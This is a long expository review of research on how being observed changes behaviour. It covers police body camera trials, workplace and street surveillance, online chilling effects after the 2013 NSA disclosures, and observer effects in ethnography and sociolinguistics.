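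The fall in complaints is the best-known positive result, but it is less certain than it looks. Its confidence interval almost reaches zero, and Lum and colleagues tested twelve outcomes. If cameras changed nothing and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would appear statistically significant would still be 46 percent. In the Washington trial, the largest to randomize individual officers, the estimate was also in the opposite direction.

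*Body-worn cameras* (2021, updated October 2026), from the College of Policing, the British police training body, rates the evidence on crime as "mixed findings". It reports the same drop in complaints, rounded to 17 percent, but takes the figure from Lum and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their result.

The summary also reports that officers with cameras wrote more citations for minor offenses such as littering, the only other significant result among the twelve outcomes. Only two studies measured this, so the result may not hold up, but it fits the prediction that filmed officers become less lenient. A system that learned from their footage might overestimate how much police care about minor offenses.

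Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, pooled 18 American studies for the American Institutes for Research. Only ten of the studies tested cameras, and the pooled estimates don't isolate the effect of cameras from that of other reforms, such as de-escalation training and education requirements. Across all the reforms, the review estimated that force was 11 percent lower (interval 25 percent lower to 5 percent higher) and complaints 18 percent lower (39 percent lower to 12 percent higher).

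In two of those camera studies, the officers were volunteers, and use of force and complaints combined fell by 31 percent. In studies of various reforms where participation was compulsory, they fell by 8 percent, which was not statistically significant. The volunteer studies were randomized, so any tendency of gentler officers to volunteer can't explain the difference between the camera and control groups. The larger drop may have occurred because volunteers were more willing to turn their cameras on. But there were only two volunteer studies, and the difference between 31 and 8 percent was not statistically significant.

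### Officers who share a camera

A camera may affect officers who aren't wearing one, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller. In Washington, about a third of calls were attended only by officers without cameras, a third only by officers with them, and a third by both. So a camera was present at about half the calls that officers without cameras attended.

If a colleague's camera restrains an officer as much as their own, a real 21 percent reduction in force would appear as only about 12 percent in the comparison. The comparison could understate the effect even more if violent incidents draw more officers and so are more likely to involve both groups.

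This could explain some of the weak results elsewhere, but it is a poor explanation for the Washington result. If the cameras had restrained everyone, the use of force should have fallen in both groups when the cameras were introduced, but Yokum and colleagues found no such change in either. Something else could have increased the use of force at the same time, but they had no evidence of that.

Body-worn cameras might also have had little effect because phones and street cameras were already recording officers. Yokum and colleagues checked this by examining force used at night, when fewer other cameras can capture what happens. They still found no effect, although they had not planned this test in advance.

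### Officers who leave the camera off

In many departments, officers decide when to record. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*, divided the ten trials by whether officers had followed the rules. They used department statements and camera data, counting a violation when a shift assigned cameras had no footage or a shift not assigned cameras had at least a minute of footage.

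| How officers used the cameras | Trials | Force in camera shifts compared with other shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the rules in both kinds of shift | 3 | 37% lower |
| Chose when to record in camera shifts, but followed the rules in other shifts | 3 | 71% higher |
| Chose when to record in both kinds of shift | 4 | No difference |

Ariel and colleagues compare a camera to a pill, which works only if the patient takes it. The comparison fits the first and last rows of the table but not the 71 percent increase, because an untaken pill shouldn't make anyone worse. One possible explanation for the increase is that turning on a camera in the middle of an argument inflames it, which would fit the researchers' advice to start recording early and tell people about it. Another is that officers were more likely to report force when they had filmed it.

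The researchers planned these comparisons before seeing the results, so they are less likely to have picked out a chance pattern. But police forces were not randomly assigned to follow the rules, and a force that gets its officers to use cameras properly may also control them better in other ways. Each group with a large effect also contains only three trials. Lum and colleagues found signs that cameras reduce force more where officers have little discretion, though some of their evidence probably comes from the same trials.

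Officers' discretion over when to record doesn't seem to explain the Washington result. Officers with cameras uploaded an average of 665 videos a year, compared with 14 for those without. On 98 percent of days in 2016, the department had at least as many videos as calls involving officers with cameras. But this compares daily totals, so two videos of a noise complaint could hide the lack of any video of a fight.

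*How Body Worn Cameras Affect the Use of Gunshots* reports that in a trial in Rocinha, a large favela in Rio de Janeiro, officers assigned to wear cameras fired fewer shots even though they refused to turn the cameras on. The reduction was especially large in tactical units. Perhaps the officers worried about having to explain why there was no footage of a shooting, in which case being answerable for the camera affected them more than being recorded.

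### Habituation and unwatched footage

If officers reacted strongly to the cameras at first but then got used to them, the average over the whole trial could have hidden the early reaction. Yokum and colleagues also compared the groups over the first 90 days after the rollout and found no significant difference in use of force or complaints. That makes an early reaction lasting several weeks unlikely.

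The trials could have missed a very short reaction. The Tanzanian clinicians in Leonard and Masatu's study returned to their normal behavior within 10 to 15 consultations. A Washington officer records 665 videos a year, which means filming that many encounters in about a week. A week of better behavior would barely affect a seven-month average and would do the public little good.

Officers may also doubt that anyone will watch. The Washington videos averaged just over 11 minutes, and at the rate officers recorded during the trial, the 1,189 officers with cameras would produce about 145,000 hours of footage a year. Watching all of it would take more than 70 people working full time, so an officer who makes a rude remark during a traffic stop can reasonably expect that no supervisor will hear it.

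The low odds of review are a less convincing explanation for the results on force, because supervisors presumably look at footage when somebody has been hurt or has complained, even if they ignore the rest. They would better explain why officers' everyday manners might not improve, but most of these studies did not measure manners.

Software that checks every recording would make misconduct much more likely to be discovered. A department could test whether this changes officers' conduct by checking the footage of a random half of them and telling those officers that it is doing so. Jefferys and colleagues mention automated processing of footage, but as a way to measure behavior more completely. The College of Policing notes that none of the three reviews behind its summary directly tested how cameras work, so the theory remains largely untested despite dozens of camera trials.

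### Force that was already lawful

Where police misconduct is rare, cameras have little to deter, and any effect may be hard to detect because most of these studies count all recorded force, including force that a supervisor would approve of. If one use of force in ten were unjustified and cameras prevented half of those, total force would fall by only 5 percent. Even the Washington trial could not detect a reduction that small, though it would matter to the people spared.

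Police misconduct may have been less common in Washington than in most cities. After federal investigators found a pattern of excessive force there in the late 1990s, the police department agreed to extensive reforms and remained under federal oversight until 2008. Yokum and colleagues suggest that this left less for cameras to improve.

*Body Worn Cameras and Racial Disparities in Police Violence* (2025) reports that cameras reduced police killings, especially in areas where police had previously killed more people. It also finds that police effort seemed to increase. Killings are too rare for most single-city trials to study, so these findings don't contradict those trials' results on ordinary force.

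### The yellow sticker experiment

Cameras can't restrain people who don't notice them. Lum and colleagues cite three studies in which most citizens did not remember whether the officer they met had been wearing one. If lack of awareness limits the cameras' effect, making them more obvious should help.

In a six-month trial in Miami Beach, Assaraf, Mouro and colleagues (2024, *Behind the yellow sticker*) tested the effect of making body-worn cameras more noticeable. Every officer in the trial wore a camera, but only randomly chosen police units had bright yellow stickers on theirs reading "VIDEO & AUDIO". Neither group had to announce the cameras. Officers already knew they were wearing cameras, so the stickers mainly affected the public's awareness of them.

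*Body-worn cameras and the ‘civilizing effect’*, an article on the police trade website Police1, reports that officers used force in 0.22 percent of encounters with stickers and 0.14 percent without, based on 36 units and about 28,400 encounters. It also reports that the stickers raised the odds of force by 147 percent. The two rates imply an increase of only about 57 percent, so the larger figure may come from a statistical model that adjusted for other factors.

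These percentages are based on very few incidents. If the encounters were evenly divided, officers used force about 31 times with stickers and 20 without. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide in about one trial in six. Assaraf and colleagues found the difference statistically significant in their models, but the result needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that stickers cause violence.

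Police1 lists several possible explanations. People may resent a label that seems to treat them as suspects, and some may become defiant. Officers may also feel that a prominent camera will back them up if they use force. The increase was larger in encounters that officers started, such as stops, where people have more reason to resent the attention. This fits the resentment explanation but doesn't rule out that officers became bolder.

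In a follow-up, *Body-worn camera footage analysis of use-of-force encounters*, Assaraf, Mouro and colleagues (2026) examined all 48 recorded encounters in which officers had used force. They looked for procedural justice, which means treating people respectfully, listening to them and explaining decisions. Officers did some of this in about 53 percent of cases, with no significant difference between the groups. But officers with stickers had more opportunities to do so and failed to use them.

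The researchers say this helps explain the extra force, but that is hard to establish from encounters that all ended in force. Officers with stickers may have missed just as many opportunities in the thousands of encounters that ended peacefully. Comparing the two kinds of encounter, using a sample of the peaceful ones, would show whether the missed opportunities contributed to the extra force.

The experiment is still good evidence against the idea that more awareness of a camera always means better behavior. It is weaker evidence on whether cameras work when officers explain them. In Rialto, officers told people that the camera was on, which may feel quite different from reading a warning on the officer's chest. A trial that randomly assigned officers to announce their cameras or keep quiet would directly test whether the announcement matters.

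### Why fewer complaints need not mean better conduct

The number of complaints depends on how officers behave and on how willing people are to complain. If 1,000 people have a bad encounter and one in ten complains, there are 100 complaints. If footage discourages 17 of those 100 people from complaining, complaints fall by 17 percent, the same drop as in the pooled estimate, even if officers behave no differently.

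Lum and colleagues give the example of someone who threatens to complain, watches the video and drops the matter. The video may have shown that the officer was right, or the person may have been embarrassed by their own behavior. Embarrassment can also keep someone with a good case from complaining. For example, a person who was drunk when an officer shoved them may not want anyone to watch the recording.

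Sorting complaints by outcome helps a little, because better conduct should reduce the number that investigators uphold, while discouraging false complaints should reduce the number they reject. Yokum and colleagues sorted the Washington complaints this way and found no significant effects. Even a clear pattern would be ambiguous, though, because footage gives investigators additional evidence, which might lead them to uphold more complaints about the same behavior.

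Figures for force can also hide a real reduction if cameras make officers report a larger share of incidents. Suppose officers without cameras use force 100 times and report 80 of those incidents. Officers with cameras use it 90 times but also report 80, because the footage would expose a false record. The department would count 80 incidents in each group and miss the 10 percent reduction in force.

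Yokum and colleagues acknowledge that cameras might increase reporting, but consider it implausible that such small effects on reported force hide a large change in unreported force. They are probably right that a large improvement would have shown up in the data, but a modest one might not have. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland cite an estimate that officers use force about twice as often as official reports suggest, which leaves plenty of room for reporting to increase.

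The hospital studies avoided this problem by using sensors. The nearest equivalent for police would be to send a researcher out with every patrol. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland considered this but couldn't afford it, and it would also have put an observer beside the officers who were supposed to be unwatched.

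## Surveillance at work, on the street and online

Monitoring software, street cameras and government logging of web traffic can stay in place for years, whereas an auditor's visit to a hospital ward ends within an hour or two. So people have time to learn what the system records and who checks it. Some respond by behaving better. Others disguise what they do, do it where it won't be recorded, or stop doing it even though it was harmless.

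### A curtain in a phone factory

For *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a phone factory in southern China that employed 14,000 people. Managers could see across floors as long as several football fields, and the color of each worker's hat showed their job. To find out what workers did when no manager was near, he placed three Chinese-born undergraduates on the assembly lines as ordinary recruits. Only three executives knew who they were.

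The students' new colleagues taught them two ways of doing many tasks, the official one and a faster one for when no outsider was in sight. One job was to put bar-coded stickers on metal chip covers. The rules required workers to handle the covers one at a time and take every board out of its rack again for scanning. Instead, they scanned the stickers while they were still on the roll and applied them with one hand, which a student thought was at least four times faster. When someone in charge stayed close by, they went back to the official method unless they were too busy.

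They also hid other things. Some stations had an extra worker, whom colleagues sent to a rest area when an important visitor came. People who had cut the fingertips off their gloves changed into whole pairs for customers. Without checking the computer, one employee wrote on the public whiteboard that the line had made 240 devices each hour.

The hiding is surprising because most of these shortcuts helped the company, and the workers earned a flat rate either way. They told the students that they could get into trouble for deviating from the rules, and that they lacked the data managers would want to support any improvement. The open floor made hiding easier, because workers could see a manager coming from a distance. But they had to post lookouts and switch to slower methods, and Bernstein saw output fall when managers were supervising, which he called a "reverse Hawthorne effect". These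 workers were mainly hiding their methods, unlike the men in the Hawthorne wiring room, who had hidden how much they could produce.

Bernstein returned ten months later with a plan to make the lines more visible. While engineers were hanging a curtain between an experimental line and its neighbor, a worker remarked that she and her coworkers would be much more productive with curtains all the way around. Bernstein tested her idea instead. He randomly chose two of the 16 lines, each with a day and a night shift, and enclosed them for five months.

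Before the change, those two lines made 216 defect-free devices an hour and the others made 219. Afterwards, the enclosed lines averaged 240 and the others 218. That is a gain of about 11.5 percent relative to the other lines, or 7 or 8 percent in analyses that allow for lasting differences between lines. Two lines are a small sample, and anything else that affected their output that summer would look like an effect of the curtain. In Bernstein's most cautious test, the gain was 21 devices an hour, with a 95 percent interval from about 2 to 40.

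He also tried to rule out the possibility that people worked harder because they felt singled out. The night shift believed the curtains were for something the day shift was doing, yet its output rose even more than the day shift's. However, the crews swapped shifts about once a month, so each soon worked days behind the same curtain. It would have been hard for either crew to keep believing that the experiment was about someone else.

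The curtain blocked the managers' view, but it also kept out people who stopped to chat or play with the parts. The workers inside also got a large screen showing their output against the target. Parsons thought a running count like this had raised output at Hawthorne. The experiment can't separate the effect of privacy from the effects of better feedback and fewer distractions.

Still, the workers did things behind the curtain that they had avoided in the open. The students listed 16 new methods the workers tried in the first week. The workers learned their neighbors' jobs so they could move to wherever work was piling up. On one line, a supervisor had everyone copy down the English error messages that kept stopping their computers, then had the messages translated and posted beside the screens.

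Managers could still follow each line's output and defects electronically, which may be why the workers didn't use their privacy to slack off. People are likely to hide what they do when the rules cover methods as well as results, when breaking the rules works better, and when they can see an inspector coming. An AI system that learned from video of the open lines would have picked up many of the slow methods, and it would have learned from the whiteboard that output hardly ever varied.

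### Theft alerts in restaurants

Monitoring improved conduct in a study of restaurant staff who were secretly stealing from their employers. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) analyzed sales at 392 American restaurants whose owners installed software to catch theft by waiters and bartenders. One common method was to pocket a customer's cash and then cancel the sale on the computer.

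The restaurants' computers had already been recording every order and sale. The new software searched those records and sent managers a weekly report of thefts too blatant for the server to explain away. The main change was therefore that someone began checking the records, which rarely happens with routine police footage. The researchers could also see thefts from before the installation that managers had not known about, so they could compare the same data on each server before and after.

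The owners didn't choose randomly which restaurants got the software first, but the supplier's installation schedule seems to have been unrelated to how much theft each one had. This let the researchers compare restaurants that had the software with others still waiting for it. In an earlier version of the paper, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) estimated that detected theft fell by 22 percent, or $24 per restaurant per week. The fall grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, whereas habituation would have made it shrink. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7 percent. Nearly all of this came from the same servers behaving differently, although those with a record of theft were also more likely to leave.

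The researchers' first explanation is that servers who could no longer steal tried to make up the money in tips by selling more and giving better service. But the theft that the software could detect was too small to explain the rise in revenue. Customers tipped about 15 percent, so a server could replace $24 of detected theft with about $160 of extra sales, and revenue rose by more than eighteen times that amount. Either servers had been stealing far more than the software could prove, in which case some of the new revenue is money they would previously have stolen, or something else made them work harder.

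The 2015 version also considers whether honest servers worked harder because the restaurant seemed fairer, or whether servers thought managers were now watching everything they did. The second possibility is ordinary reactivity, spreading from the monitored act to the rest of the job. Some servers may also have switched to kinds of theft that the software didn't recognize, but that would not explain why sales went up.

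Managers got good information about results in both this study and Bernstein's. In the restaurants, monitoring targeted harmful conduct, and servers had an honest way to earn more. In the factory, open observation made workers abandon useful conduct, and they gained nothing by revealing it. Monitoring is more likely to improve behavior under conditions like those in the restaurants.

### Badges that record hand washing

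The dispensers in Jena counted hand cleaning but couldn't identify who was doing it. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied radio badges that recorded when each caregiver used a dispenser. More than 5,200 caregivers at 42 American hospitals wore them. The 71 hospital units in the study started using the badges at different times over three years, which helped the researchers separate the effect of the badges from general trends.

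According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, dispenser use rose from 28.4 times per bed per day to 46 when the tracking began. Use did not change among staff without badges. It kept rising among tracked staff until the twentieth month, then declined, and after three years was back at its level in the first month of tracking. The researchers calculated that the decline would take ten years to cancel the whole gain. The Tanzanian clinicians' reaction wore off much faster, perhaps because the researcher in the room had no continuing power over them.

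Staats and colleagues reported in a 2015 conference abstract that units with stronger existing norms of hand washing gained more from the badges. Kohli and colleagues similarly found that observation helped high-performing units more. Monitoring may work best where colleagues already agree on what counts as a good record.

Nine units later stopped tracking individuals, and hand cleaning there fell below what it had been before the badges arrived. How far below is uncertain. UCLA Anderson Review gives averages of 35 uses before the study and 28.4 after the tracking stopped, but it also gives 28.4 for the units before tracking began, so one of these numbers may be a mistake.

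The researchers suspect "crowding out", in which an external reason for doing something replaces a person's own reason. For example, a nurse who cleaned her hands to protect patients starts doing it because of the badge, and has neither reason once the badge is removed. In Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, Dai acknowledges that the researchers have no data on the psychology. Because the nine units were not assigned at random, another possible explanation is that a hospital that gives up on tracking has lost interest in hand hygiene generally. Staff may also have concluded from the removal that management no longer cared.

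If crowding out is the explanation, surveillance can change how people behave when nobody is watching. A researcher who measured unwatched behavior after a monitoring program would then find worse behavior than one who measured it before the program. Both measurements would be accurate, but only the earlier one would show how people behaved before they were monitored.

### Why monitoring has no average effect on performance

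The monitoring in the restaurants and hospitals counted a specific act, but across workplaces in general, electronic monitoring does not seem to improve performance. In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 70 samples and calculated how closely monitoring was related to four outcomes.

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
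|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behavior | 0.09 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. The correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress is small, since monitoring accounts for only about 1 percent of the differences in stress between people. Counterproductive behavior includes loafing, wasting the employer's resources and humiliating coworkers. Monitoring is supposed to reduce it, but the positive correlation means that more monitoring goes with more of this behavior. This doesn't establish that monitoring causes misconduct, because a company with a misconduct problem has more reason to install monitoring.

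Other reviews agree about performance. *Electronic Monitoring at Work* (König, 2024) concludes that the overall effect appears neutral. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found no improvement in performance when monitoring had no explicit purpose, and more positive attitudes among workers when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

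Explaining the monitoring may not protect workers from stress, however. *An expanded view on electronic monitoring* (Siegel, König and Jörg, 2025) surveyed blue-collar workers in 29 German organizations and found that those under more monitoring reported more stress. The relationship was no weaker when workers thought the monitoring was meant to help them develop or when their team leaders involved them in decisions.

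An average near zero can also result from large effects in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues argue that monitoring makes employees feel that their employer treats them as objects. Some become hostile, are ruder to colleagues and do worse work, while others concentrate on solving problems and do better. An online experiment, a workplace survey and a ten-day diary study supported this account. These opposing reactions could explain the near-zero average. A simpler possible explanation is that many systems record things employees can't easily change or don't care about.

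Performance also depends on what gets measured. *The Invisible Eye* reports that call center workers handled calls better when assessments were closer together. The assessments covered call quality, so a gain should be easiest to find there, and a monitoring system can miss a loss elsewhere in the job.

Martin Edwards of the University of Queensland and his colleagues looked for such losses in a survey of 283 British employees, described in Inside State Government's *Employee performance monitoring proves a pitfall for HR, study finds*. The more intensively an organization measured its employees, the more they neglected work that it didn't measure, such as mentoring or warning about a risk. They also didn't put more effort into the measured work. The survey can't show that measurement caused the neglect, since an organization under pressure may measure more and also leave people less time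 to help each other. But the pattern was weaker where employees thought the organization was fair, which suggests people are more willing to do unmeasured work if they trust someone to notice it.

Surveillance can move effort or misconduct from one place to another, an effect called displacement. It is most likely when a system covers only part of a job, people know which part, and their pay or prospects depend on the record. Companies that log employees' computer activity to train AI might face the same problem if staff know which activity counts.

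Laboratory experiments are a poor guide to adaptations like these. In one study that Siegel, König and Lazar cite, undergraduates put wooden pegs into a box for five minutes, which is too short a time to learn what a monitoring system misses or to develop much resentment of it. The reviewers think laboratory studies probably underestimate how strongly monitoring is related to satisfaction, stress and performance in real jobs.

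### Cameras on streets and roads

Most people recorded by security cameras, or closed-circuit television (CCTV), have no employer to impress and can walk away. Piza, Welsh, Farrington and Thomas reviewed forty years of evaluations in *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019) and found a modest overall reduction in crime. The reduction was largest in car parks and for offenses such as vehicle crime, and there was no significant effect on violent crime. Schemes in which staff actively monitored the cameras reduced crime more than schemes with passive recording.

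Fear of punishment explains this pattern fairly well. A car thief can choose a different car or a different night, and so has time to consider the chance of arrest before deciding. Someone who throws a punch outside a bar may not be thinking about the camera. Active monitoring also makes police more likely to arrive while the thief is still there.

Most evaluations compare an area that gets cameras with a similar area that doesn't, and few are randomized. Authorities often install cameras after a period of high crime, so regression toward the mean can look like an effect of the cameras. Cameras may also increase reporting, as with police records of force, because an operator may report a fight that nobody else would have. A thief who avoids a filmed car park may steal from the next street instead, so researchers also have to measure crime in the surrounding streets to show that it fell overall.

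Displacement is easier to see with fixed speed cameras, because researchers can measure a car's speed along the whole road. *Behavioural effects of fixed speed cameras on motorways* (De Pauw and colleagues, 2014) reports such measurements from Flanders. Drivers slowed down as they approached the camera and sped up again after passing it, which researchers sometimes call the kangaroo effect.

Suppose the limit is 100 kilometers an hour, and a driver travels 10 kilometers at 120, slowing to 100 only for the one kilometer around the camera. The camera records a speed within the limit, but the driver's average over the whole distance is about 118. Slowing down at the camera is still useful if the authorities put it at a dangerous junction, but the camera's record is almost worthless as evidence of how that person likes to drive.

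Drivers can slow down only near a fixed speed camera because its position is known and its range is short. Average-speed cameras time a car between two distant points, so braking briefly at each one doesn't help. Drivers can still speed on roads without cameras, but they have to keep their average speed within the limit over the whole monitored stretch.

### Searches and reading after the 2013 disclosures

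Internet users have no such markers of where surveillance begins and ends. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, which revealed how much online communication the agency could collect. The surveillance had been going on for years, but public knowledge of it changed that month, so researchers could treat the disclosures as a natural experiment, an event outside their control that can partly stand in for an experimental treatment.

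A chilling effect is the avoidance of lawful behavior for fear of being watched. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), Penney looked for one in monthly views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, which he chose from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Views dropped after the 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance, and the trend changed from rising to falling, which suggests that the effect was more than a brief scare.

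Interest in terrorism depends on the news, which could also explain the drop. Two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon in April 2013, and readers who looked up bombs and terrorist groups that spring might have lost interest by summer without any thought of surveillance. A spike shortly before the disclosures can also distort the estimated size of the drop, which is measured against a projection of the earlier trend. Gradual changes, such as readers moving from computers to phones, cause similar problems.

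Penney compared the terrorism articles with articles on other subjects, where views did not show the same drop. This helps to rule out a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic, but does less to rule out a decline in curiosity about terrorism, because interest in the other subjects is unlikely to depend on the same news. The ideal comparison would be with readers of the same articles who hadn't heard about the disclosures, but page counts can't identify them.

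Marthews and Tucker addressed part of this problem in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. They used Google's figures on the popularity of search terms in several countries, and asked people to rate how likely each term was to get them into trouble with the US government. After the disclosures, searches for terms rated as risky fell relative to searches for terms rated as safe. Having outsiders rate the terms made it harder for the researchers to pick comparison topics that suited their theory. Using several countries made it less likely that a local event explained the result.

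But risky terms still differ from safe ones in ways other than risk, such as how much searches for them depend on the news. Google's public figures also show a term's relative popularity rather than its number of searches, so a term's score can fall because people are searching more for other things. The two studies are more convincing together because they used different websites and methods. But they relied on the same event and partly on the same subject matter, so an unrelated change in interest in terrorism could have affected both.

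Neither study followed individuals, so a fall in traffic doesn't show whether people stopped looking for information or looked for it elsewhere. Someone worried about Google's records could switch to a search engine that promises not to keep any, or ask a friend. Whether people stopped looking or looked elsewhere, a system that learned their interests from the search log would mistake caution for a lack of interest.

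Surveillance seems most likely to suppress an activity when people can easily do without it and can't tell what might attract suspicion. A driver approaching a speed camera knows the limit, but a student curious about a terrorist group doesn't know which article, if any, would put their name on a list, so the safest choice is to read none of them.

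## Ethnography and recordings of everyday life

Ethnographers study people by living or working among them. They can follow individuals and ask them what they were thinking, but those individuals nearly always know that a researcher is there. In a guide to judging such research, LeCompte and Goetz (1982) list observer effects among the threats to its validity, along with others that Campbell and Stanley had identified in experiments. They still thought validity might be ethnography's main strength, partly because ethnographers watch people in ordinary surroundings and usually stay six months to three years.

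A long stay probably reduces reactivity, since few people can keep up an act for a year. It also makes reactivity harder to measure. If villagers quarrel more openly in the tenth month than in the first, they may have got used to the ethnographer, or a failed harvest may have caused more quarrels. LeCompte and Goetz describe how ethnographers use documents and informants' memories to reconstruct the period before they arrived, but these sources rarely show how often people quarreled.

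### The observer's paradox

Linguists have the same problem with speech, because many people talk more carefully to a stranger with a tape recorder. William Labov's *Some principles of linguistic methodology* (1972) calls this the observer's paradox, since linguists have to "observe how people speak when they are not being observed."

William Labov argued that everyone has several styles of speech, which linguists can rank by how much attention speakers pay to their own words. The style that gets the least attention, which he called the vernacular, is the most regular and therefore the most useful to linguists. But any systematic observation makes people pay attention to how they talk, and even the tape recorder has a "variable but persistent effect."

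Labov developed his methods in New York City, where he counted, for example, how often people began "thing" with a "t" instead of a "th." *The Isolation of Contextual Styles*, his account of that work, treats formal interviews as normally producing only careful speech. To elicit casual speech, he asked people whether they had ever been in serious danger of being killed. An 18-year-old at a maritime school told him about hanging from a masthead by his fingernails after his rope gave way. He laughed and breathed hard as he told the story, and he pronounced "thinking" as "t'inkin'."

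A speaker can drop the careful style in the middle of an interview. This is weaker evidence of how he talks when no linguist is around, because excitement also changes speech. Labov identified casual speech partly by laughter and by changes in pitch, tempo and breathing, which favored excited passages over calm but unguarded speech, such as asking a friend to pass the salt.

Group recordings depend less on excitement. In Atlanta, an interviewer asked a family after dinner whether there was a natural limit to how long people live. They were soon arguing about whether housework had become too easy, until the mother silenced her son-in-law with "Men has never worked!" The conversation continued for another five minutes without the interviewer's help. Labov thought that other pressures in such groups largely overrode the recorder's effect, not that people forgot it was there. This is plausible,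 since people arguing with their family are probably more concerned with answering each other than with how a linguist will judge their grammar.

Labov also listened to strangers on street corners and asked them for directions. These people didn't know they were in a study, but he knew very little about them. He therefore recommended combining methods that have different weaknesses. If long interviews and anonymous observation give the same result, the interview is unlikely to have caused it.

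There may be no general way to estimate everyday speech from interview speech. Cukor-Avila (2022), in *Is the sociolinguistic interview a useful tool for gathering data*, reports on 67 African American residents of a Texas community whom researchers recorded in several kinds of interview, some alone and some with friends. The researchers counted how often people left out a form of "be," as in "she nice," or the "-s" in "she walks." The kind of interview affected some people's grammar but not others', and the same person was not always consistent across interviews.

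Assuming that people have no more language than they use when observed can harm them. In *Finding out about children's language* (2025), a republished talk from 1971, Labov describes a test in which adults showed kindergarten children a photograph and asked for a story about it. A girl named Eunice did not respond to the first requests, at one point staying silent for ten seconds, and eventually said "Ball." The psychologists in charge decided that the children had too little language for lessons based on their own speech, so they bought a program designed to teach the children a "new language."

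Labov granted that such a record accurately shows how a child behaves in front of that adult. The psychologists were wrong to treat it as a measure of what the child could say. The testers also gave orders such as "Talk to me!", so the silence wasn't purely a reaction to being observed.

### What a performance can reveal

Some ethnographers deny that reactivity spoils their work. Monahan and Fisher (2010), cited in *Agency and Agendas* (Mosher, Long and colleagues, 2017), argue that ethnography is no less objective than other methods, since all knowledge is partial, and that a performance staged for a researcher can reveal important truths about a culture. They also describe informants who behaved questionably in front of them as evidence that people don't always censor themselves.

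Staged behavior can be informative, within limits. A review of research methods, *Using Qualitative Methods to Understand the Interconnections Between Cities and Health*, explains that it may reveal how people see themselves and want others to see them. If parents turn off the television and read to their children whenever an ethnographer visits, she learns that they think reading is what good families do, or at least that they expect her to think so. She also learns that they own books and know how to read aloud.

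An ethnographer who sees a family reading during her visits doesn't learn how often they read. A family that reads every night and one that reads only for visitors can behave the same way in front of her, and visiting more often won't help her tell them apart. To estimate the frequency, she needs evidence from evenings when she isn't there, such as library records or a child's remark.

A performance needs careful interpretation even as evidence of norms, because people perform for a particular audience. For example, a visitor whom Bernstein's phone workers associated with management would have seen only the official method, and might have mistaken it for the workers' own idea of a good way to do the job.

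Monahan and Fisher are also right that people don't always hide their misconduct. The men in the Hawthorne wiring room enforced their limit on output in front of an observer. But an ethnographer who sees five thefts in a month can't tell how many others were hidden from her. Some people, such as teenagers who want to shock an adult, may also misbehave because she is watching, so a month without her might have fewer than five thefts.

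How much people hold back also depends on who is listening. Mosher, a white Canadian, was learning Dutch in Amsterdam while she studied volunteers who coached newcomers in the language. Native Dutch people took her for a sympathetic listener and often criticized those they saw as foreign. They might have said much less to a researcher whose parents came from Morocco. Mosher and colleagues call this kind of influence the "observed effect," in which participants' aims and their ideas about the researcher shape what she can find out.

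Becoming an insider doesn't stop a researcher from affecting what people say. Labov found that many members of a community could not speak as freely to a researcher from that community as they could to a stranger, presumably because they were less likely to see the stranger again. An ethnographer who stays for two years may therefore hear some things that a newcomer wouldn't, but stop hearing others.

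### Counting reactions in the Peruvian Amazon

Few field researchers have tried to measure how much people react to them. Harvey and colleagues tried during a study of malaria prevention in the Peruvian Amazon, described in *They'll Change What They're Doing If They Know that You're Watching* (2009). In sixty observations over nine months, observers wrote down everything people did that might have been a reaction to their presence. The researchers then reread these notes repeatedly as they sorted them into categories.

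Harvey and colleagues found 339 episodes of reactivity, or between five and six per observation. Only two involved behavior that the malaria study examined. They conclude that reactivity is common but need not bias a study's results. That is convincing for conspicuous reactions. A woman who stops cooking to offer the observer a seat is reacting to being observed, but this doesn't make her family look better protected against malaria.

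Observers using this method can't count reactions they don't recognize. If a father put his children under a mosquito net because he had a visitor, the observer would see an ordinary bedtime. Such reactions are the most likely to bias the study and the least likely to look odd, since a person who wants to make a good impression has good reason to act naturally. In the Bangladeshi soap study, an observer looking for strange behavior would have seen only people washing their hands.

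Two is therefore a minimum. The true number may still have been small, because some ways of preventing malaria are hard to adopt on the spot. For example, a family that doesn't own a net can't hang one when a guest arrives.

Counts like these are also a poor guide to habituation. If the number of episodes fell from one month to the next, families might be reacting less, or the observers might have grown so used to being offered a seat that they no longer wrote it down. Campbell and Stanley called this second kind of change "instrument decay."

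### Family dinners

Jacob, Tennenbaum and colleagues (1994), in *Reactivity Effects During Naturalistic Observation of Distressed and Nondistressed Families*, made audio recordings of families at dinner, sometimes as obtrusively as possible and sometimes as unobtrusively as possible. They coded what people said in both conditions rather than relying on an observer's judgment of what looked unnatural. They found few differences between the conditions.

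Their sample included both distressed and non-distressed families. This was useful because distressed families may have more to hide. If only the distressed families behaved better when recorded, a comparison of the two groups would underestimate the difference in how family members treat each other. Jiménez-Buedo calls this malignant reactivity.

An unobtrusive recording is still a recording, so if both conditions made a family equally polite, comparing them would not reveal the change. But there are good reasons to expect observation to have little effect on family dinners. Family members already talk in front of people who will remember what they say, and much of their talk is habit. A child who whines for dessert is negotiating with a parent and has little to gain from impressing whoever later hears the tape.

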